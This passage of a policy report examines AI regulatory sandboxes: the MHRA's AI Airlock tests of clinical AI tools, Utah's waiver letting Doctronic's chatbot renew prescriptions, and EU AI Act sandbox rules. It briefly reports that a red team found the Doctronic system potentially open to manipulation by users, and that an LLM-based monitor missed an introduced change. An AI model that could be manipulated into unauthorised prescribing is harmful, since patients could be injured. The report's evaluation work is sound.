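The Shell accounted for most of the improvement in both the simulated and the real consultations. The Context Guardrail clearly helped in the simulated ones. In the real ones, it had no significant effect in the company's statistical analysis, which used the share of each note that was flagged, probably because real users rarely try to manipulate the system. The MHRA took this as a warning that developers may prepare for attacks that seldom happen and miss the variety of ordinary use. Correspondence with the company would not have revealed the guardrail's lack of effect in real consultations, because the company did not know about it beforehand.

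The 39% figure covers unsupported statements of any kind, not only dangerous ones. One flagged note recorded advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, which the doctor had not given. Another recorded that the patient had never worked with asbestos, which nobody had said. Errors like these matter, but most are less serious than a wrong prescription. With both safeguards on, 0.3% of simulated notes raised a concern about a diagnosis and 1% about a prescription. Some improvement was also bound to follow, because the measure counts only unsupported statements and the Shell removes them. Another language model judged the notes, rather than a panel of clinicians.

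Even so, the test produced information that the ordinary process would not have, about a product already used in clinics across Britain. Experts advising the Airlock pointed out that nobody checks a Class I product's stated purpose when it enters the market.

### Invented answers to clinical questions

SmartGuideline, made by AutoMedica, answers doctors' questions about treatment. Language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, called hallucinations, which the standards for managing risk in medical devices barely cover. The pilot tested whether retrieval-augmented generation could reduce this risk enough for the existing standards to be adequate. With this design, SmartGuideline first looks up relevant passages in a trusted source, mainly national clinical guidelines, and then writes its answer from them.

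Doctors put questions to either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o without knowing which. Reviewers checked 436 answers from each. They found no hallucinations in SmartGuideline's answers and 23, or 5.3%, in ChatGPT-4o's. SmartGuideline failed to answer five times and ChatGPT-4o three times.

The difference is too large to be chance. But zero in 436 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%, which would mean many false answers in a busy health service. An earlier version of SmartGuideline also produced no hallucinations, but it failed to answer 8.5% of questions, so making the system safer made it less useful until AutoMedica improved the design. The study counted an omission only when the system gave no usable response, so an answer that left out an important warning would not have counted.

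The MHRA then recommended that guidance encourage retrieval-augmented generation and new safety tests after any change to a model. Encouraging retrieval-augmented generation goes further than the evidence, because AutoMedica compared one product with one general chatbot and did not have time to try the method with other models.

### Watching for trouble after release

An AI product can get worse after launch because patients, equipment or the underlying model change, which developers call drift. Doctors may also stop checking a system that is usually right. Both phases tested ways to notice these problems early.

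In the pilot, the company Newton's Tree used a dashboard called FAMOS to monitor chest X-ray software at hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow. The dashboard tracked the quality of incoming images, the software's outputs and how often human readers agreed with them. Agreement rose over time in Glasgow and stayed roughly level in Leeds. The summary of the pilot report describes this as over-reliance at one site. The case study is rightly more cautious. The analysis was interim, each site had only four readers, and one reader could have caused the trend. Glasgow's readers were all trainees, some working at night, while three of the four in Leeds had more than ten years' experience. Rising agreement is a reason to investigate, but it can't show that readers were accepting wrong answers from the software.

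The phase 2 test looked further at what monitoring can miss. It involved Safe Summarisation, a tool NHS England is developing to condense the notes from a hospital stay. The tool runs on a general-purpose model from an outside supplier, who may update or withdraw it. NHS England wanted to know whether it could manage such changes through a predetermined change control plan, an advance agreement on which updates a developer may make and which checks each must pass. The test used only synthetic patient notes.

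The team first replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Summaries became more complete and concise but harder to read. Although the new model was more capable, the swap therefore did not meet one of the team's criteria, that no score should get significantly worse.

Next, the team introduced an invented disease halfway through a four-week set of notes to test whether the monitoring would detect the change, and it did not. The team offered two explanations. One was that the summariser could infer roughly what the disease was from the surrounding text, so there may have been little harm to detect. The other was that the language model scoring the summaries had no more information about the disease than the one writing them, so it could have missed real mistakes. Scores fell only after the team removed the symptoms and other details from the affected notes.

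The scores were unreliable. The completeness score varied widely when the team ran the same notes 500 times, and nobody had yet calibrated the scoring model. The team dropped a planned test of over-reliance because it lacked both time and an established group of users. In general, tests that keep the output away from patient care can be run safely without a waiver, but they show little about how clinicians behave when the output affects care, or whether patients do better.

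### How independent the findings are

Eleven products is a small sample, and their makers all volunteered, so the pilot has the same selection problem as fintech sandboxes. The pilot also favoured developers who already had data and a place to test. Its independent evaluation found that many participants shared a strong commitment to safety.

In phase 2, the companies and NHS England ran all the virtual and real-world tests and analysed the results themselves. The MHRA helped shape the questions and methods, then wrote the overall findings. In the pilot, its Airlock team did not see the test datasets or review the products' technical files. The MHRA says that the aim was to expose problems in regulation, not to decide whether a product complied, and that some files did not exist yet. That explanation is fair for a workshop on unclear rules, but it is weaker when the agency cites a hallucination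 rate as grounds for new guidance.

The MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) also acknowledges the pilot's compressed timetable and describes the tests as a snapshot of longer work by the developers. The MHRA paid the University of Nottingham to evaluate the pilot and the research agency Woodnewton to evaluate phase 2. These evaluations mostly examined how well the programme ran and what participants thought of it, and did not repeat the technical tests.

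### What the regulator has changed

The pilot produced 40 recommendations and phase 2 another 31. Some would ease the burden on developers, such as allowing updates agreed in advance, while others would add to it, such as requiring evidence that human checking still works after users have come to trust a product. That mixture is some evidence of regulatory learning. But the recommendations are not binding, and the MHRA states that the phase 2 report is not formal guidance.

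Of the ideas tested in the Airlock, change control plans most closely match a proposed rule. Participants said the lack of a legal basis for these plans was a significant barrier, and while the MHRA was preparing its phase 2 report, the government published draft regulations that would provide one. This doesn't establish that the Airlock caused the change, because the MHRA had already issued principles on such plans and regulators in other countries were working on them too. The draft provisions leave out Class I devices, the category NHS England intends to use for Safe Summarisation, so the tool that tested the plans most fully would not be able to use them.

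The new duties to monitor devices after sale have even less to do with the sandbox. They date from 2024, before the pilot had any results, and the pilot's workshop took them as its starting point.

The other route to influence is the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA launched in September 2025 to advise it on a new framework. The MHRA's programme page, *AI Airlock*, states that findings from the sandbox informed the Commission. This is probably true, since the agency ran the sandbox and set up the Commission. However, the two programme reports do not trace any binding rule or finished guidance to a particular test. Woodnewton found that participants' most consistent concern was that the work needed to lead to clearer guidance and policy change. The MHRA accepts this and has made turning findings into guidance a priority for phase 3, which has government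 funding for three years from April 2026.

So the Airlock supports half of the learning hypothesis. It has produced findings about products and rules, some of them unwelcome to the developers, but no rule change has clearly followed from them yet. It produced these findings without granting any regulatory relief.

### The mental health Airlock

On 23 November 2026 the MHRA opened applications for a separate sandbox for mental health technology, which it will run with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the body that evaluates treatments for the health service. The project is part of a programme funded by the health charity Wellcome and will build on the National Commission's recommendations. It aims to work out what evidence these products need and how regulators should judge them (MHRA, *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation*, 2026). NICE will use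 a unit where it can try new evaluation methods without affecting its live decisions.

The announcement cites research suggesting that 37% of adults have used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Some of those chatbots may be medical devices, but the MHRA has no power over any that are not. Phase 2 showed how hard it is to draw that boundary. Numan, a digital healthcare company, brought a chatbot that coaches people on its weight-loss programme, and it describes the chatbot as a wellbeing product. Workshop participants gave weight to labels and disclaimers when they discussed such products in the abstract, but they judged realistic examples by what the chatbot did. It began to look like a medical device when it explained a patient's own blood results. Mental health chatbots raise the same difficulty, because a general assistant can move from small talk to something like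 therapy within one conversation. Its developer may never have claimed a medical purpose, and so would have little reason to apply to the sandbox.

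## What happened when Utah waived its rules for AI prescription renewals?

Utah has suspended rules so that an AI system can make decisions that affect real patients, a kind of test that Britain's AI Airlock has avoided. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic's chatbot would renew existing prescriptions, a job that Utah law reserves for licensed clinicians. For now a doctor approves each renewal, but the agreement allows that check to be phased out. The state has published the contract, some results and its correspondence with critics, so outsiders can follow this waiver sandbox more closely than most.

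### The law behind the waiver

In 2024 Utah passed SB 149, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the "AI office") in the Department of Commerce. The AI office can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with a company, which the Utah Legislature defined as an agreement that lets a participant use AI despite a law or rule that might otherwise prevent it. SB 149 also requires doctors and other regulated professionals to prominently disclose their use of generative AI, as McDermott's *How the Utah AI Policy Act Impacts Health Professionals* explains.

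The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can grant relief only if the agency that regulates the field also signs the agreement, and the first term can't exceed 12 months, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, each agreement must set limits on users and locations and list the safeguards. Any law the agreement doesn't expressly waive still applies.

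Two smaller agreements came before Doctronic's, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI Governance*. One covered ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and the other covered Dentacor, which helps diagnose certain dental conditions. ElizaChat's relief was mostly a grace period. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* records that the company had 30 days to correct the problem if the app strayed into a conversation that requires a therapist's licence.

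### What the Doctronic contract allows

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the final contract, despite its title. The parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025, more than two months before the public announcement.

The relief consists of promises by the Division of Professional Licensing not to enforce certain rules. The division will not treat Doctronic's renewals as unlicensed practice. It relaxes several telehealth rules as long as the system follows an agreed procedure, and it excuses the system from keeping a medical record for each patient and giving the patient access to it. It also promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI authorised, if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient.

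In the contract, the licensing authority promises not to act against the named prescribers, which matters most once doctors stop checking renewals in advance. The AI office tells the public that an accountable, licensed doctor is named on every renewal and that the licensing standards for those doctors are "untouched", but this is hard to reconcile with the promise. Patients keep their legal remedies, including the right to sue, and privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure laws still apply. The office can end the contract at any time for any reason.

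A patient who wants a renewal creates an account, proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national source of pharmacy records. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests the drug requires. If the answers fit the system's guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI produced the renewal and can also refer it to a doctor.

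The system is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose. Its list of about 190 drugs leaves out controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. The original list ranged from vitamins and hay fever tablets to apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

Doctronic must send the state a monthly report showing how many renewals the system accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints or harm to patients that the company learns of. The contract sets out three phases of medical review:

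- *Phase 1, the first 250 patients.* A doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- *Phase 2, the next 1,000 patients.* The system sends renewals itself, and a doctor reviews every one afterwards.
- *Phase 3, everyone after that.* Doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The contract lists the measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no score that Doctronic must reach. Utah was stricter with Legion Health, whose system renews psychiatric drugs. That later agreement requires doctors to agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

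### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. These results are based on reviews by Doctronic's own doctors, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The incident record and red-team findings come from a separate status update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote after about three months of operation.

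| Finding | Result | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of cases | Doctronic |
| First doctor agreed with the renewal | 91% of those | Doctronic's doctors |
| First or second doctor agreed | 97% of those | Doctronic's doctors |
| AI referred the case to a doctor | 28% of cases | Doctronic |
| Doctor agreed with the referral | 69% of those | Doctronic's doctors |
| Serious safety incidents | None reported | Doctronic and the public |
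| Resistance to deliberate misuse | Potential weaknesses found | Outside red team |

Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small, but neither it nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the percentages.

The 91% figure, which counts only the first doctor's agreement with the AI, is more informative than the 97%, which counts agreement by either doctor. A second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information before renewing, and sided with the AI in about two thirds of them. This second review could only raise the score, because it didn't cover the renewals that the first doctor approved, some of which a second doctor might have questioned. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a favourable blog post, gives only the 97% figure. Both figures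 are below the 98% that Utah later required of Legion, although Legion's list of drugs is much narrower.

In the remaining 9% of recommended renewals, or about 6.5% of all requests, the first doctor wanted something further, such as a laboratory result. Doctors more often disagreed because they thought the AI had been too cautious, which happened in 31% of its referrals, or nearly 9% of all requests. The AI office welcomed this caution in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. The earlier agreement rates would then be a weaker guide to how the system behaves.

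The doctors also judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about a symptom, they might have had no way to notice. And their agreement with the AI does not show that patients did well on the renewed drug.

Even so, the pilot gave the state a more relevant figure than the one it had before. The Department of Commerce had earlier cited a match of more than 99% between the AI and human doctors, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). That figure apparently comes from a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases and the leading diagnosis in 81%. Treating urgent-care patients is a different task from renewing long-term medication. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Utah should have demanded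 data on renewals before the launch.

The published results might not have required a waiver. They all come from phase 1, when a licensed doctor made the final decision, and a company could collect much the same data by having its software draft recommendations for doctors to check. The waiver becomes essential in phase 2, which Doctronic had not reached seven months after the launch.

The red team, whose job was to attack the system, found that it was potentially vulnerable to deliberate manipulation by users. The AI office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely and that hard stops would prevent the unauthorised supply of controlled drugs. This judgement is reasonable for honest patients, but it is less reassuring about people who lie to obtain other drugs on the list. The office acknowledged that it had only anecdotal evidence of benefits, such as praise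 for round-the-clock service and support for several languages. It had put off most measurement of benefits until later phases.

### How much a clean record can show

How reassuring it is to have no serious incidents depends on the number of cases. Suppose that every renewal has the same unknown probability p of causing serious harm, and that one renewal does not affect another. The chance that n renewals in a row cause no serious harm is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest harm rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

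(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So −np ≈ −3, and:

p ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of a clean record would be less than 5%, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound. The same rule gives the 0.7% limit for SmartGuideline's hallucinations in the Airlock.

The best available sample size for phase 1 is the 250 patients in the contract. If each had one renewal and none came to serious harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious harm would be 3/250, or 1.2% (about one in 83). Phase 2, with 1,000 patients, would lower the bound to 0.3% if it also had no serious harm. Showing with the same confidence that serious harm is rarer than one in 10,000 would take 30,000 renewals without any.

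Even the 1.2% reflects the AI and a doctor working together, because in phase 1 a doctor could stop a dangerous renewal. The severity of the AI's disagreements with doctors is better evidence about the AI alone. Doctronic's analyses rated none of the reported cases above "minor-to-moderate" risk.

The rule also assumes that the state learns of every serious harm. A patient who develops internal bleeding two months after a renewal may go to a hospital that knows nothing about the pilot. If the state hears about only half of such cases, the upper bound doubles to 0.6%, even if no serious harm is reported in phase 2. The evidence in phase 3 is also weaker because doctors review only a sample of renewals. If the system issued 10,000 renewals and doctors found no serious errors in a random 5% of them, there could still be about 60 serious errors among the 10,000.

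Spreading the cases over many drugs also meant that the original threshold of 250 amounted to little more than one case per drug, so the system could have moved to phase 2 with almost no experience of blood thinners. The AI office has since fixed much of this. Each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and only with the office's approval. But the new threshold counts prescriptions rather than patients, and Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients quickly return for a second or third. If 250 prescriptions came from only 100 people, the state would have less evidence than the formula implies.

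### The medical board asks for a halt

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the AI office to suspend the programme immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members, eight doctors and three physician assistants, signed the letter. They wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that a renewal is a clinical decision that requires a clinician to consider side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that assessment, they wrote, patients who keep renewing may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

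The board's chair, Alan Smith, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, and that he often finds a patient's condition has changed after six months. The American College of Physicians raised a similar concern about any system that approves renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time.

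The state refused the next day. The heads of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the AI office pointed out in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor still approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the pilot included many of their changes. They described the board's role as advisory, invited it to review the data, and complained that members should have agreed on the letter in a public meeting. Doctronic told Axios that it was following the process as designed.

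The state's answer is convincing about phase 1, because doctors were approving every renewal, so a suspension would have protected few patients and stopped the flow of data. But the board also objected to where the programme was heading. The state replied only that each phase must prove safe before the next begins, and the contract sets no numerical standard for safety. The board had a much stronger case about consultation. Doctronic's proposal had presented the pilot as a chance for the state medical board to learn and shape policy, yet the board heard about it after the fact.

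Both sides have economic interests. A director at the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank that promotes laws to license AI medical services, attributed resistance mainly to doctors' fears for their income. The objections still have to be judged on their merits, and the state later accepted several of them.

### Health records, liability and risky drugs

Critics wanted the AI to see a patient's full health record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not recent blood tests, blood pressure or a doctor's reasons for stopping a treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, lists three options. The office could require Doctronic to retrieve the record or hold a free telehealth appointment before renewing a prescription, have it recommend those steps and note the reason if a patient declined, or change nothing. The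 office chose the second option.

The office mainly argued that ordinary care often falls short of the ideal too. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without a prescriber's approval, and busy practices renew many prescriptions with little individual review. The office also worried about access, citing an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. That number overstates how much a strict rule would have limited access, because a patient without records could have taken the free appointment instead. The office conceded that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

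The memo's weakest claim is that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which a full record would matter most. The list included metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memo itself names kidney tests as relevant. A few pages later, the office proposed requiring laboratory results for three drugs that reduce clotting and for the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone.

Those proposals would make the pilot safer. Patients on the three anti-clotting drugs would answer screening questions about bleeding before every renewal and see a doctor around day 90. The office also proposed removing flecainide, and the state has since taken it off the list along with butalbital, an ingredient in some headache medicines. The office says it was responding to concerns raised by members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards. These changes are examples of regulatory learning, but they came from experts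 reading a list of drugs, which did not require a live test.

The memo also showed that Doctronic's terms of service undercut the promise that patients could sue. The terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It now says that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either insure against it or set aside their own funds. These rules would have protected patients better if they had been in place before the first one signed up. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary for *JAMA Health Forum*, Stanford health policy and law professor Michelle Mello had already called the contract unclear on who is accountable for injuries. The state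 later listed Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group.

### Federal law without federal action

A state can waive only its own rules. Federal law may treat Doctronic's software as a medical device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must review before sale. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* explains that federal misbranding law may also be an obstacle, because it requires a licensed practitioner to do the prescribing. Doctronic considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

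An FDA spokesperson said that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot but was committed to encouraging innovation. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the FDA has indicated it will take a hands-off approach under the current administration. If so, Doctronic benefits from a second form of regulatory relief, one with no end date, safeguards or reporting duties. A later administration could end it by enforcing the same law. The SANDBOX Act, a bill in Congress, would instead create a formal process for federal waivers.

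In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), Bressman calls the sandbox a flawed regulatory playbook and would prefer a licensing system for AI, with common standards for readiness like those that medicine developed for doctors. Utah's own slide presentation to the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, lists physician-style licensing among several possible long-term models, with FDA evaluation followed by a "digital residency" under state monitoring.

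### From renewals to first prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah went beyond renewals by allowing Nolla Health's system to diagnose acne in adults and issue a first prescription for it, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The system uses photographs of the face and structured medical questions, and it can prescribe only treatments approved in advance. The pilot covers creams and gels, not pills, and excludes severe acne and anyone pregnant or breastfeeding. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

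A doctor must approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes alone and a doctor reviews the cases daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. By the 3/n rule, if doctors found no errors in the first two stages, the upper bounds on the error rate would be 3% and 0.6%. Those bounds are loose, but a small trial is easier to defend here because a wrongly chosen acne cream is usually far less dangerous than a wrongly renewed blood thinner. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases.

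The state has tightened its terms since signing with Doctronic. For pilots that start new treatment, the AI office's FAQ now describes a first stage in which two independent doctors approve each prescription. To advance, a company needs at least 95% agreement, and its system must never have missed a mandatory stop. The company must report any severe injury to regulators within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full medical review. The office now also meets regularly with a working group from the medical board.

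Two other companies received approval at the same time, though neither had started by 8 October. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercises for women. The state announced outside evaluators along with the new pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The evaluators will vet new proposals, while auditing firms and academic health organisations examine decision logs and stress-test the safeguards. This addresses the biggest weakness in the Doctronic results, which is that the company's own doctors assessed its work. The state had already started an independent review of those results.

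Utah has learned a good deal about how to run a pilot, so later participants face stricter terms. Only the legislature or the licensing agency can change the general rules on who may prescribe, and none of the prescription pilots has yet led to such a change. Doctronic's first term ran out in October 2026, and the AI office had to decide whether to extend it. The office had also asked the medical board for help with about 40 new proposals.

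## How do the European and British general AI sandboxes work, and do they reach frontier models?

The AI pilots described so far concern medicine, where a product usually has one task and a regulator that knows the field. The European Union and Britain have also designed general sandboxes for AI products from almost any industry, which in principle could accommodate a frontier model more easily. The EU's sandboxes are based on a law already in force, although member states have until August 2027 to open one. Britain has proposed suspending legal rules for selected firms, but so far it has started only an advisory programme for legal services.

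### From application to exit under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and are built into other products. The Act uses "model" for the trained component and "AI system" for the product around it, such as a chatbot with its interface, tools and filters. Articles 57 to 63, which set up the sandboxes and a separate regime for testing outside them, are about systems.

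Each EU member state must have at least one sandbox, alone or jointly with others. A start-up with software for ranking job applicants, for example, would apply to a national authority. *Article 58*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows any provider that meets the selection criteria to enter and gives the authority three months to answer an application.

The start-up and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines the plan as a document describing the objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements of the work. The work must be time-limited and take place before the product goes on the market. Article 57 doesn't limit how long the work can last or how many people it can affect, so both depend on the plan.

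During the test, the authority explains what the Act requires, helps the company identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and checks whether its safeguards work. A hiring tool processes personal data, so the data protection authority must help supervise that part of the project. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes a sandbox's purpose in *AI regulatory sandboxes* as examining new and complex legal questions so that a product complies with the law before launch.

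The authority keeps all its ordinary powers. If the test reveals a significant risk, the company has to reduce it. If no effective remedy exists, the authority can suspend the test or the company's participation, temporarily or permanently, and must inform the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI. But the same paragraph, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, requires authorities to use their discretion with the aim of supporting innovation. The article lists five objectives for sandboxes, which include regulatory learning but not safety. Allen's worry about regulators becoming cheerleaders applies here because the law directs them to support innovation.

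At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the company's activities, the results and the lessons learned. The company can show this report to the bodies that assess compliance, which must take it "positively into account" and speed up their work to a reasonable extent. This is a commercial benefit, but the company must still pass the ordinary assessment before it can sell its product.

An exit report becomes public only if the company and the authority both agree. Even the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, need the company's agreement to read it, so a company could keep the details of an embarrassing result from them. But each authority must publish an annual report, or an abstract of one, with incidents, lessons and any recommendations for revising the Act, so the incident itself should appear there. These annual reports are the place to start when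 judging whether the sandboxes produce regulatory learning.

### What the sandbox does not waive

Article 57 of the AI Act can protect sandbox participants from fines, but it does not let authorities waive duties under the Act. Many of those duties begin only when a company puts its product on the market or into service, so a company still developing one has little to be excused from. Authorities cannot fine a participant for infringing the Act if it keeps to the plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The same applies to other laws, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible for those laws helped supervise the test and gave guidance.

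A participant remains liable for any damage the experiment does to other people. Applicants could still bring whatever claims the law allows if the hiring tool discriminated against them during a live trial. The authority can still order the company to correct the product, and the Act's bans still apply, including those on social scoring and harmful manipulation. In the terms used here, this is an advisory sandbox with limited regulatory relief.

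The sentence on liability mentions both "providers" and "prospective providers", but the sentence on fines mentions only prospective providers. A start-up preparing its first product plainly qualifies for protection from fines. It is less clear whether a large company would qualify while testing changes to a product it already sells, and frontier developers update their products constantly.

Article 59 comes closest to a waiver. It lets participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the system serves a substantial public interest in a field such as health or energy and other data would not be good enough. Participants must process the data in an isolated environment, delete it afterwards, and not use it to make decisions about the people concerned. Article 63 lets small companies follow some quality-management rules in a simpler way, whether or not they are in a sandbox.

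### Tests on real people outside a sandbox

A company can also test a high-risk system on real people without joining a sandbox. Under Article 60, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the company submits a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules this out. In Utah, by contrast, two state agencies had to sign Doctronic's agreement before the company could begin.

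The test can last six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. People must give informed consent, with an exception for some police uses, and can withdraw at any time. The company must report serious incidents and be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. A hiring tool can meet this last requirement because a person can reconsider a rejected applicant.

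Article 60 originally covered only a list of sensitive uses, including employment, education and credit. Amendments in 2026 extended it to systems in products such as medical devices and toys. They also added Article 60a, which allows countries to set up their own testing frameworks for AI in vehicles, aircraft and machinery. These frameworks must adopt most of the conditions in Article 60, but they need not require that outputs be reversible, probably because physical accidents such as collisions can't be undone.

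This regime doesn't naturally cover frontier models, because both articles apply to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its purpose. A hiring tool built on a frontier model would qualify, but the model itself would not, nor would a general assistant with no high-risk purpose.

### The 2026 amendments and the AI Office's sandbox

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It requires national sandboxes to be operational by 2 August 2027, a year later than planned. It also postpones most of the duties that participants would be preparing for. According to CMS's *The EU's Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules for standalone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028.

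A country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day will therefore have four months before the standalone rules take effect, while the FCA's tests normally last around six. Companies may still get useful advice in that time, but authorities will have little chance to write guidance based on completed tests before everyone must comply. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, before any country had to have a sandbox.

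The amendments also allow the AI Office to run a sandbox for the whole EU. The law sets no deadline, but the plan has been to open one from 2028. It would cover the AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly under Article 75(1), mainly those built on a general-purpose model developed by the same company or corporate group. It would also be open to AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, defined as one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

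| Example | Could it enter the AI Office's sandbox? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model on its own | No | The sandbox covers systems |
| A developer's chatbot on its own model | Yes | One company made both |
| A start-up's chatbot on another company's model | No | National authorities supervise it |
| An AI feature in a very large search engine | Yes | The platform rule covers it, whoever made the model |
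| A developer's AI medical device on its own model | No | Regulated products are an exception |

There are further exceptions for critical infrastructure, courts, and some systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. Outside those exceptions, the legal text is fairly clear that the EU-level sandbox would cover certain systems built on general-purpose models, but not the models themselves.

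A frontier developer could still enter the sandbox with, for example, a new coding agent built on its latest model, and testing the agent would also reveal something about the model. But the sandbox plan and the exit report would concern the agent. The developer has separate duties for the model, which for the most capable models include assessing and reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. Only the Commission can enforce those duties, and the amendments do not suspend them for sandbox participants.

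The consequences are less certain if the test exposes a breach of the model rules. Article 57 protects participants from fines for "infringements of this Regulation", which, read literally, includes the rules for models. A narrower reading would limit the protection to the system being tested, since that is what the authority gave guidance about. The narrower reading makes more sense, because otherwise a developer could use a trial of one product to avoid fines over the model behind all its products. The AI Office would need to settle this before admitting its first large developer.

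Small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, would have priority, as would "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger. Yet few small companies would qualify, because an applicant generally has to have made its own general-purpose model or be supplying AI for a very large platform. OpenAI or Google could still apply, since priority does not exclude other companies. According to the amending regulation, the priority is meant to foster innovation and the uptake of AI. A sandbox meant to investigate the dangers of frontier models would have reason to put the largest developers first.

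Those developers might not want to join the sandbox anyway. The AI Office would both run it and police the systems in it, with powers to inspect company premises, copy records and impose fines, so a developer that disclosed a fault would be disclosing it to its own regulator. The good-faith protection reduces this risk, but the Act already exempts most research and testing before release, so developers can do that work without a sandbox.

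### Unfinished rules and early experience

The Commission must still adopt an implementing regulation under Article 58, which will set detailed common rules for matters such as eligibility, applications, monitoring and exit. Its consultation on a draft closed on 30 December 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*, small companies would take part free of charge, while authorities could recover their costs from larger ones.

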